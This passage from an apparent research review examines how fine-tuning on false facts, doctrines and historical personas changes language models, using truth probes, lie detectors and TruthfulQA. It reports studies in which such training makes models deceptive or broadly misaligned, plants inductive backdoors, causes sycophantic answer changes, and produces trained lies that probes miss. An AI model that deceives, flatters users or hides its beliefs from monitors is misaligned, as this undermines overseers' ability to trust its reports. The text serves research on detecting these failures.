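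The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, the editing methods' average scores ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Models nearly always applied an edit to other names for the same person, but they were much worse at drawing its logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. With one method, GPT-J drew 53.8 percent of the logical consequences when the edited facts were chosen at random, but only 5.5 percent when they concerned popular subjects. An edit to a popular subject has more consequences because more facts depend on it.

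Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of this method for each of three models. The models gave their original answer in only about 20 to 27 percent of these cases. In the rest, they declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The edit had often disrupted the old knowledge without replacing it with anything coherent.

Asking an unedited model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better than editing its weights, so the models could reason about a change described in the prompt. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical consequences as the hardest part of the problem. Training on synthetic documents works better, as the advice to finance students to study psychology showed, perhaps partly because the documents state many of the consequences themselves.

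### Damage to connected facts

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how changing a fact affects a model's answers about more distant facts. The researchers built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, in which two facts are connected if they share a person, place or other entity. They fine-tuned four models on false replacements, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France, mixed with correct answers on other subjects. They then retested each model on questions it had answered correctly before, about facts up to five connections from the replaced ones.

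Errors appeared at every distance. In about 139,000 tests across the four models, roughly 36 percent of previously correct answers became wrong. The error rate was 64 percent when names were very similar, but fewer than 1 percent of the tests involved such names, so they explain few of the errors.

These errors do not show that the models had revised related facts to fit the false claim. If Lyon were the capital, the French parliament might well be there, but a French painter's birthplace would not change. The error rate counts wrong answers of both kinds, along with correct answers whose wording the scoring program did not recognise. It also does not separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

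Zhang and colleagues found that correct answers were more likely to become wrong if they were entities that many other facts also point to. They measured how well connected the answer is, not how firmly the model knew the fact, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models resist claims that contradict strong prior knowledge. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses "United States" whenever it is unsure will often be right, and a small change in how it guesses would look like forgetting.

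The blog post *what happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes on two small Llama models to look for more orderly changes. One implanted claim was that the result of a calculation depends on where you perform it. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's average probability for this claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The average for related statements that the claim made more likely rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and the average for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28, as they would in a consistent revision. False baking instructions did not have this effect in the same model. The probability of the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probabilities of related statements hardly changed.

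The post also reports that beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 shifted more than those near the middle, and concludes that strong beliefs offer little protection. That conclusion is doubtful, because a probability near 0 can barely move except upwards. Extreme values would also tend to move towards the middle if fine-tuning only made the measurements noisier.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers three explanations for the damage to true facts: fine-tuning teaches models to answer regardless of what they know, new facts use up limited storage, or facts about similar things interfere because the network stores them in overlapping ways. It favours the third. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise uses the overlap between two stored facts to predict whether an edit to one will disturb the other. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025)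 found a similar pattern when they deleted knowledge instead of adding it. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology reduced its accuracy most on the subjects closest to what was removed.

Training a model on claims that contradict what it has learned can also damage its recall of unrelated facts. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes training models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones, and finally on 1,000 claims that contradicted the new ones. The last step badly damaged recall of the original 2,000 facts, even though the contradictory claims had nothing to do with them. Flat-earth training could therefore make a model worse at answering questions about flight times, or even chemistry, without making any of its answers consistent with a flat earth.

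### Old astronomy in a modern model

The nearest test with a real doctrine used *geocentric* astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle a stationary earth. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on a general collection of texts and then fine-tuned on old astronomical ones. The share of its continuations that were explicitly geocentric was 3.3 percent before fine-tuning and 1.9 percent afterwards. But the model wrote more speculatively and hedged more, like a scholar from before Copernicus, and it mentioned the earth's motion less often.

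The same texts had more effect on Qwen, a model with much more prior knowledge. Its use of premodern kinds of explanation rose from about 31 to 65 percent, and geocentric continuations rose from about 8 percent to between 14 and 16 percent. Geocentric continuations remained a minority even though the texts argued directly for geocentrism. The model learned the old astronomers' way of writing more readily than their conclusions. Similarly, the Classical Chinese model described the internet in the vocabulary of Qing officials.

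### Training a model to say what it does not believe

False training answers can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers to 15 percent of harmless questions after training on bad medical advice, and to 17 percent after training on risky financial advice.

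Emergent misalignment and loss of truthfulness are different effects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 58 percent of the models trained on medical data showed both.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless false answers can have the same effect. They used questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each question, they had a model write a wrong answer and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answer "Madrid" is at the lowest level, and a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico is at the highest.

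They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60 percent after training on the most wrong mathematics. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other subjects, and the models lost little general ability.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to answers of each level. The less probability it gave to the answers it was later trained on, the more misaligned it became (the correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another). After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions but still preferred the correct answer when both appeared in a multiple-choice list, which suggests that it kept both answers. Results from a truth probe were mixed, since the probe became worse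 at telling the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. Another explanation is that the model infers what kind of person gives such answers. An honest person might make a small arithmetic mistake, but someone who says the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying. As the answers get worse, a deceptive speaker becomes the more likely source, and deceptive speakers also behave badly on other subjects. Both explanations predict the correlation the researchers found. But the wrong answers did not come from a shared false theory, so the experiment does not show what a coherent false system would do.

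### The same false fact as an assertion and as a story

A second experiment in the same study addresses this question more directly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the model clearly favored the true version. These included the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and facts taught in school about Pluto and the largest ocean. For each fact, they trained one model on true answers and two on false ones.

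The two sets of false answers made the same claim, for instance that Britain had voted to remain, but the researchers generated them with different instructions. For the *instructed* version, they told the model writing the answers to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never to admit that it was false. For the *immersive* version, they described a world in which Britain had stayed, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained models saw only questions and answers.

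To measure how much of the original belief was left, they gave a truth probe true and false statements about each fact and calculated

margin = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by s makes the margin comparable between facts. A large positive margin means that the model still represents the true version as truer. A negative margin means that the false version has overtaken it.

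Among the models trained on instructed answers, misalignment rose with the margin, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its margin predicted. The immersive answers pushed the margin below zero in most models, so according to the probe, those models had revised the established fact. The immersive answers also produced less misalignment than the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, both kinds of answers produced the same amount of misalignment on one of the two sets of questions.

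A false claim may therefore do less harm to a model's character if the model comes to believe it. However, the experiment does not show that the story's coherence made the difference. The instructed answers came from a model told to be wrong, and traces of that instruction may have remained in the text. A simple word-counting program could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89 percent of the time, though only by wording tied to each fact. Misalignment was still lower for the immersive version at the same margin, so surviving belief does not fully explain the difference. A cleaner comparison would use the immersive instructions for both sets and vary only how well the surrounding details fit together.

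Safety filters flagged at most about 2 percent of the false answers in either version, compared with at least 76 percent of the bad medical and financial advice.

If the result holds for larger bodies of text, it matters whether the writers believed their claims. Homeopaths mostly believe what they write, so their textbooks resemble the immersive answers more than the instructed ones. Training on them would be more likely to make a model believe in homeopathy than to make it deceptive. Training on conspiracy writing by people who knew they were lying might be more likely to make a model deceptive, but only if the text contained signs that they were lying.

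### Old names for birds

A model can also infer a historical period from a few words. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer with outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this.

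None of the training answers were about inventions, so the model's outdated views about technology are clear spillover from the bird names. The source-mixture formula offers an explanation. Nineteenth-century writers used these names routinely, whereas hardly any modern writer uses only these names and is otherwise up to date. The old names therefore make a nineteenth-century writer a much more probable source, and such a writer would also have old views about technology. A model could learn a rule that applies only to birds, but to answer like a Victorian in general, it only has to switch to a kind of speaker it can already imitate.

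The result suggests a risk in fine-tuning a model on a doctrine's distinctive vocabulary. A model trained on the names of homeopathic remedies, for example, might also pick up a homeopath's opinions on vaccines, even if the documents never mentioned vaccines. The experiment does not show whether the model lost its modern knowledge or only stopped using it, as a model can do when asked to play a historical figure.

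Repeated questions can help detect such hidden knowledge. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes asking models the same questions many times and counting the different positions they take. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took an average of about 1.06 positions per question, after weighting each position by how often it came up. Narrow fine-tuning multiplied this number by about 1.1 to 2.3. A model that alternates between two accounts has not settled the conflict between them. But the two least consistent models had also become much worse at school mathematics, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage.

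### Losing track of what is real

Synthetic documents often describe invented companies, researchers and products as if they existed. Nutter and colleagues found that training on such documents makes models more likely to call invented things real, even ones the documents never mention. They call this *reality drift*.

Researchers tested whether language models treated an entity as real by having them complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" for real entities such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and invented names such as tavoxidine. Most of the documents used to train the models described an AI model with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. After this training, the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from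 1 to 55 percent.

Nutter and colleagues also tried *grafting*. They trained a model on the documents after pretraining but before chat training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. The table shows the average probability of "real" for real entities minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points. A model that told them apart perfectly would score 100.

| Model and documents | Before training | Finished chatbot trained on the documents | Grafting |
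|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unusual habits | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unusual habits | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

Documents about false facts did much less damage than documents about unusual habits, but the model still lost about a quarter of its ability to tell real names from made-up ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* repeats the test on a smaller Qwen model. Training on documents about a single false fact again made the model worse at telling real entities from invented ones, but the model trained to adopt any claim in its tag kept most of that ability.

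Adding a fixed tag to the start of every document removed much of the drift, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. The tag partly worked as a source cue, unlike the warnings Slocum and colleagues put on documents about plausible false claims. The model may have learned to treat unfamiliar names as real only in documents with the tag.

The order of training seems to matter even more. In one experiment, Nutter and colleagues mixed the documents with ordinary web text, trained an unfinished model on the mixture, and only then taught it to follow instructions. This model treated the entities in the documents as real, but the average probability it gave to the existence of other made-up entities was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. Nutter and colleagues infer that reality drift is mostly a side effect of training a finished chatbot on synthetic documents.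 The experiment covered only one unusual habit, and its chat training was much shorter than a commercial developer's. Still, models learn real pseudoscience during pretraining, so experiments on finished chatbots probably overstate how much pseudoscience confuses models about what exists.

### Whether a false system can overturn a fact it never mentions

None of these experiments shows a coherent false system overturning a firmly established fact without direct training against that fact. Established facts can change even when the training text does not mention them, but these changes look like damage to a model's knowledge rather than inferences from a false account. The documents about AI models did not mention Harry Potter, and an AI model's habit of promoting itself does not imply that he exists. Most of the facts that Zhang and colleagues' models lost had no direct connection to the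 false update.

The claim that arithmetic depends on location shifted the probe's ratings of related statements in the direction it implied, but those ratings had started at roughly even odds, so the statements were not firmly established for that model. The training on old bird names comes closest to overriding a well-established fact. The telegraph answer fits the nineteenth century, contradicts a fact well established in every modern model, and did not come from any training example. But old bird names are not a false theory, and the model was probably answering as a different speaker without having changed its beliefs.

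Training directly against established facts had mixed results. Training on the immersive answers reversed the probe's classification of most of the 12 facts. After training on geocentric texts, however, only a minority of the model's answers were geocentric, and the model trained on a cubic law of gravity abandoned it as soon as someone asked it to look for errors. One difference is that a changed referendum result contradicts few other facts the model has learned, while a changed law of gravity is inconsistent with every known orbit.

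The flight time from Santiago to Auckland would directly test whether a model fine-tuned on flat-earth documents applies the flat map to journeys, if the documents never mention journeys or distances. An answer of 26 hours, the time the flat map implies, in both plain conversation and navigation code would show that it does. An answer of 17 hours, which fits neither the flat map nor the globe, would suggest that fine-tuning had damaged the model's knowledge.

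## What models represent internally while voicing a false worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues applied truth probes to models playing historical figures, to find out whether a model that asserts outdated science also represents it as true. The model's answers alone can't show this, because a model that calls the telegraph a recent invention may still represent modern knowledge internally.

### Two kinds of false claim

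Role-play might change a probe's score for every statement simply because the model is processing a different kind of text. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of claim, both false today. *Era-believed* claims are ones the historical figure would probably have accepted. For Charles Darwin, one such claim is that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves. *Era-false* claims cover similar topics, but the figure would have rejected them. If a model playing Darwin came to share his worldview, the probe's scores should rise for era-believed claims but not for era-false ones.

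The study used 15 characters. Ten were real people, including the Greek historian Thucydides, the medieval scientist Ibn al-Haytham, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, so that the results depended less on individual biographies. Claude generated 120 claims of each kind for each character, half about the character's own field and half about general beliefs of the period. Each list is therefore a collection of a period's mistakes rather than one coherent false system.

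### From a prompt to character training

The researchers' lightest method of creating a character was a system prompt describing the person's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. They also put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the conversation, without naming the person, and fine-tuned models on 300 answers in the character's voice.

The deepest method was Open Character Training. It starts with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. A second model answers questions from this description, and the target model is trained to produce answers like those instead of its own. The target model then trains on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment.

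The models took on the characters. When asked for their name, birthplace and occupation, versions of Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, they did so only half the time, mostly for the more famous people.

To test commitment, the researchers made the model assert a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

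### How far the false claims moved towards "true"

The table gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for simple false statements and 1 is the average for simple true ones.

| Training | Gain in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
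| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Misalignment training | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's output much more than its internal representation of what is true. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim but stayed in character. It defended 64.9 percent of the period's true beliefs, 14.2 percent of the period's false beliefs, and 0.5 percent of the era-false claims.

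The claims that people of the era believed ended at 0.43 on the probe's scale, so they must have started at about 0.38. Even before any role-play, the model represented these old theories as less clearly false than a simple mistake about a city.

Open Character Training had a larger effect, but its size is uncertain. At layer 30 of the model's 80 layers, era-believed claims gained 0.124 relative to era-false ones. At layer 56 the gain was 0.201, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produced none. These figures come from probes retrained on each character's model. The original model's probe gave a gain of only 0.04, which rose to 0.39 when the researchers recalibrated its scale on the trained model. The gain was positive in every version, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight to a substantial effect.

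This deeper training also lowered the model's confidence in modern knowledge. Confidence in true claims that the character's period rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s, fell relative to confidence in truths that the period accepted. The original probe did not detect this change, but the models' behaviour supports it, since they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

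Misalignment training affected a different set of claims. The gain of 0.28 is the average for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, although the training text was medical advice. Ordinary factual errors gained only 0.01. The 56 percent in the table covers all 13 kinds of false claim tested. The misaligned models stood by false claims of every kind, including simple factual errors, so that figure partly measures a general tendency not to back down. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play. A model trained to play Ada Lovelace on as many examples as the misaligned model defended 3.3 percent of its false claims, compared with 45.8 percent for the misaligned model.

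### What the character would accept and what is true

Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the model represents truth separately from what people of the era believed. They trained another probe to tell era-believed claims from era-false ones, and it was right 95.2 percent of the time, so the model's activity contains information about what somebody of the period would have accepted. They then compared this probe's direction with the truth probe's using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The result was −0.003, an angle of about 90.2 degrees.

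Because the direction for a character's opinions is at right angles to the direction for truth, a statement that Darwin would have accepted need not lie further towards "true", as it should if the model represented his opinions as a kind of truth. The model can therefore represent that Darwin would agree about the ether without representing the ether as real, as separation requires.

The angle between two directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the similarity between two truth probes predicts whether one will work on the other's statements. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent of the variation. Giving more weight to directions in which the model's activity varies raised this to 98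 percent. Two directions can therefore seem unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity and still have a good deal in common.

A better argument is that the truth probe did not score the era-believed claims higher than the era-false ones. Its average raw score was −1.10 for the era-believed claims and −0.97 for the era-false claims, compared with +0.41 for true beliefs of the period. The other probe may have detected the kind of claim as much as the period's opinion, because the instructions for era-false claims asked for invented historical events as well as wrong science.

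The separation was also incomplete. Taking on a character lowered the truth probe's raw scores for every kind of statement, but least for claims believed in the character's era. In Llama, biographical facts about other people produced about three-quarters of this smaller drop, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced more than a third, so it is weak evidence that the model treats a character's beliefs as slightly more true. The effect depended on facts about the character only in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

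### Whether truth probes measure truth

All of this assumes that the probe measures truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that this assumption can fail. They trained probes on an early Llama model with statements about animals, cities and other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes classified 81 to 83 percent of these correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

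They thought that more varied examples would probably solve the problem with "not", but that a classifier could still use anything that correlates with its labels. True statements about cities are also familiar, probable and widely accepted, so a probe that detected any of these properties would pass the usual tests.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied that the weaker models were at fault. They trained probes on positive statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama 2 7B, worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. They counted anything better than chance as success, which is a low standard. They also showed that probes cannot create the signal on their own. Probes separated true from false statements about animals perfectly on the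 trained model, but little better than chance on a model with random weights.

Scores near the middle are also hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". An ordinary probe has to call such a statement true or false, but they found that the models represent it with a separate signal, and that they do not represent "false" as simply the reverse of "true". The old theories' score of 0.43 could therefore mean that the model is undecided about them, or only that the probe works badly on this sort of claim.

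Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might track coherence or likelihood, and they report several checks. They trained the probe on plain text, but when they used it on chat conversations, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time at layer 56. Results were similar when they rescored the claims as statements by the model instead of the user. For Open Character Training, they removed the direction that separates era-believed from era-false claims, and 61 percent of the relative gain remained.

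The researchers' most useful check compares probe scores with behaviour, claim by claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, models defended about 7 percent of the claims people believed in that era when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent when it was one standard deviation above. The link persisted when the researchers used the change in each score instead of the score itself, so differences in how plausible the old theories sound do not fully explain it.

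However, this comparison used layer 30, and in chat format the plain-text probe performed no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A probe that fails to separate simple truths from falsehoods at that layer but still predicts what the model will defend may be detecting something other than truth. The figure of 0.124 for Open Character Training comes from the same layer, so it is less reliable than the results at layer 56.

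### Truth inside a story or a conversation

Even a reliable probe may detect truth relative to some context. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on real-world facts also worked on the fictional ones. This matters for doctrines with their own rules, such as astrology. "Leos are proud" is correct within astrology, as the Frodo claim is within Tolkien's fiction, so a high probe score might mean only that the model has learned what the doctrine says.

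The same probes mostly failed when a model had changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when a model had been told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a false statement was the expected one. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them, so models may have a general signal for truth that researchers can miss if they train on only one kind of example.

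In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model's internal representation of true and false answers reversed. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in Indian tradition) and ends by calling itself a god. They added yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and used a probe to score how factual the model represented each answer as being. At the start, the correct answers about chakras scored as more factual. By the end, the false ones did, while scores for general science hardly changed. The share of chakra questions that the model itself answered correctly fell from 78 percent to zero.

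Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play because it was easy to undo, although the reversal seems to conflict with the finding that role-play is shallow. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with each change of speaker. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly restored the correct ratings. An openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect.

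The conflict may be partly about what counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to one conversation or to a character. The chakra result is consistent with an underlying model that has not absorbed the doctrine but temporarily works as if it had during a conversation.

### Astrologers, flat-earthers and phlogiston chemists

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the probe study that comes closest to covering pseudoscience people still believe. In it, three models played 15 characters, each set up by a short prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The other characters include an astrologer, a conspiracy theorist, a phlogiston chemist, a Victorian who blames disease on bad air, and several people from fictional worlds. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the models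 also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. This produced 8,916 answers, half of them true and half false.

A probe could classify these answers well just by detecting which prompt came before them, because only the characters gave false answers. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. Even after a prompt for a conspiracy theorist, a probe that measures truth should score the assistant's statement that the moon landing was real higher than the false answer.

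They added three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the *likelihood* test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the correct one. In the *character-belief* test, the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but doesn't have to say so. In the *instruction* test, the prompt requires square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and a wrong answer is in square ones.

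The table shows how often four of the probes ranked a correct answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B. Chance is 50 percent, and a lower figure means the probe tends to rank the false answer higher.

| Probe's training | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character belief | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements as plain text | 62.8% | 60.7% | 98.2% | 62.1% | 7.0% |
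| Simple statements in chat format | 89.9% | 88.5% | 100% | 79.1% | 10.5% |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 90.1% | 32.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 14.1% |
| New probe | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new probe differs from the one in the second row mainly in its training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to give the wrong answer, but still labelled the correct answer as true. The probe could no longer succeed by detecting whether an answer was likely or followed instructions, so its perfect scores on the likelihood and instruction tests are unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more informative, because its training included no astrologers or flat-earthers.

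The plain-text probe resembles the one in the role-play study, but the researchers read it at layer 18, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that such a probe works on chat text only in deeper layers. The low scores in the first row therefore don't refute the role-play results. The instruction test casts more doubt on those results because a character prompt is also an instruction. A probe that partly tracks whether the model is following instructions would overstate how strongly the model represents the character's claims as true.

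In Llama, the new probe did worst on the wizard from Harry Potter and the citizen from Star Trek, scoring about 89 percent when both kinds of answer had the same prompt. It scored higher on every real doctrine. This is good evidence that when a prompt makes Llama speak as an astrologer or a phlogiston chemist, its activity still distinguishes the truth from what it is saying, although the tests covered only single questions. The probe also worked on Gemma 3 27B, the model in the chakra experiment, but nobody has reported trying it on a conversation as long as the one in that experiment.

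### Playing Darwin and learning astrology

A model playing Darwin has an unusually clear cue about whose claims it is voicing, since the prompt names a man who died in 1882 and lists what he could not have known. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that such characters are roles already available to the model, and that a prompt or light fine-tuning only selects one. They used the same 300 fine-tuning questions for every character, including one about a smell that takes the person back somewhere. This training taught the model how a character talks but very little false science.

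The role-play results show that a model can voice a doctrine without representing it as true, but not that it learned astrology this way. Living astrologers write in modern English and present their claims as current knowledge, and many horoscopes appear without any rebuttal. A person who asks what an August birthday means for a marriage also doesn't ask the model to play a character.

False claims that a model acquires in training may also be harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie*, trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors based on internal activity worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but were much less accurate when the lie came from training.

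The misalignment experiments offer a little evidence about conspiracy theories. After training on bad medical advice, scores for claims such as a staged moon landing and a flat earth under a dome rose by 0.16 in Llama and 0.18 in one Qwen model, but only 0.02 in another. The training text contained no conspiracy theories, so the effect spilled over from the medical advice, though its size varied a good deal between models. None of these probe studies tests a model speaking as a homeopath.

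von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. That choice suited their purpose, which was to find out whether a probe can recover what a model demonstrably knows. But it removed every question on which an assistant had already adopted the doctrine's answer, and those are the questions where absorption would show. To find them, researchers have to put neutral questions to ordinary assistants and see which false answers come back.

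## Tests of deployed models on conspiracy and pseudoscience claims

A chatbot that has learned a system of false claims can be expected to repeat them when someone asks an ordinary question. The best-known test of this is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The questions cover subjects including health, law, conspiracies and superstitions.

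The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, blamed the American government when asked who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

With the most helpful prompt, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The 58 percent figure overstates the model's performance because "No comment" counts as truthful. Only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative.

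### Larger models and popular myths

Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues thought this was because larger models predict their training text better, including the myths in it.

The researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which could also have lowered its score. But the same trend appeared in a family of models they had not used for this selection, and in a multiple-choice version, where small models could not gain by being vague. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

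GPT-3 was not trained as an assistant, so its answers depended on what kind of text the prompt resembled. In the source-mixture formula, the word "really" in a question about 11 September makes the source more likely to be a conspiracy writer. GPT-3 could therefore have given the false answer because the wording was misleading, even if it separates sources well.

Later results suggest that the trend can reverse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse. On six of them, performance fell as models got larger, then rose again in the largest models.

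In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) reports a similar curve for TruthfulQA itself, using 63 models without chat training. Scores fell with size among small models and rose with size among larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no fall. This would fit the idea that a model's answers depend on how often its training text repeats a myth, but the families also differ in design.

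Some of Amin's evidence is weaker than it looks. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a common-sense test rose, with a correlation of −0.989. The correlation includes models of up to 12 billion parameters, well past the supposed turning point of 3.5 billion, so any recovery within the family must be slight.

Training after pretraining can raise or lower truthfulness scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training models on human preferences lowered their TruthfulQA accuracy by an average of 25 percent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated that a model ten times as large as another needs about an eleventh as many training examples to reach the same level of truthfulness. The difference is much smaller if the target is instead set relative to each model's starting error, so larger models may need fewer examples partly because they start closer to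 the target.

### What a TruthfulQA score measures now

Current scores are hard to interpret because the true answers differ from the false ones in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, studied the newer version of the test, in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negations. The classifier identified the true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation mattered most. 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones.

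IBM's Granite 3.3 8B had the best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, at 66.9 percent. By September, the classifier's accuracy was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models listed, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*. The leaderboard tests whether models answer the questions correctly, so its scores are not directly comparable to the classifier's accuracy. The list also seems to lack the strongest models, since a model with only 8 billion parameters led it in May. Namjoo and colleagues note that recent models come close to human performance on the two-choice version.

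Style can also mislead researchers who use TruthfulQA to build truth probes. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of several small models, using the test's true and false answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer, rather than the true one, was longer and contained negation and hedging. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 27 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. After they removed the 314 TruthfulQA pairs in which style was most useful for picking the true answer, the figure rose to 45 percent.

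TruthfulQA also counts a claim as false if it is true only within a belief system such as astrology, for example "Libras have friendly personalities". But an answer that Leos are proud could reflect separation if the model interprets the question as being about astrology. A better test of absorption would be to ask for advice on hiring someone born on 5 August and see whether the model predicts that the person will be proud.

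TruthfulQA gives no separate score for astrology or homeopathy. This is a serious gap, because models probably learn homeopathy's claims more easily than those of the conspiracy theories researchers usually test.

### A questionnaire about conspiracies

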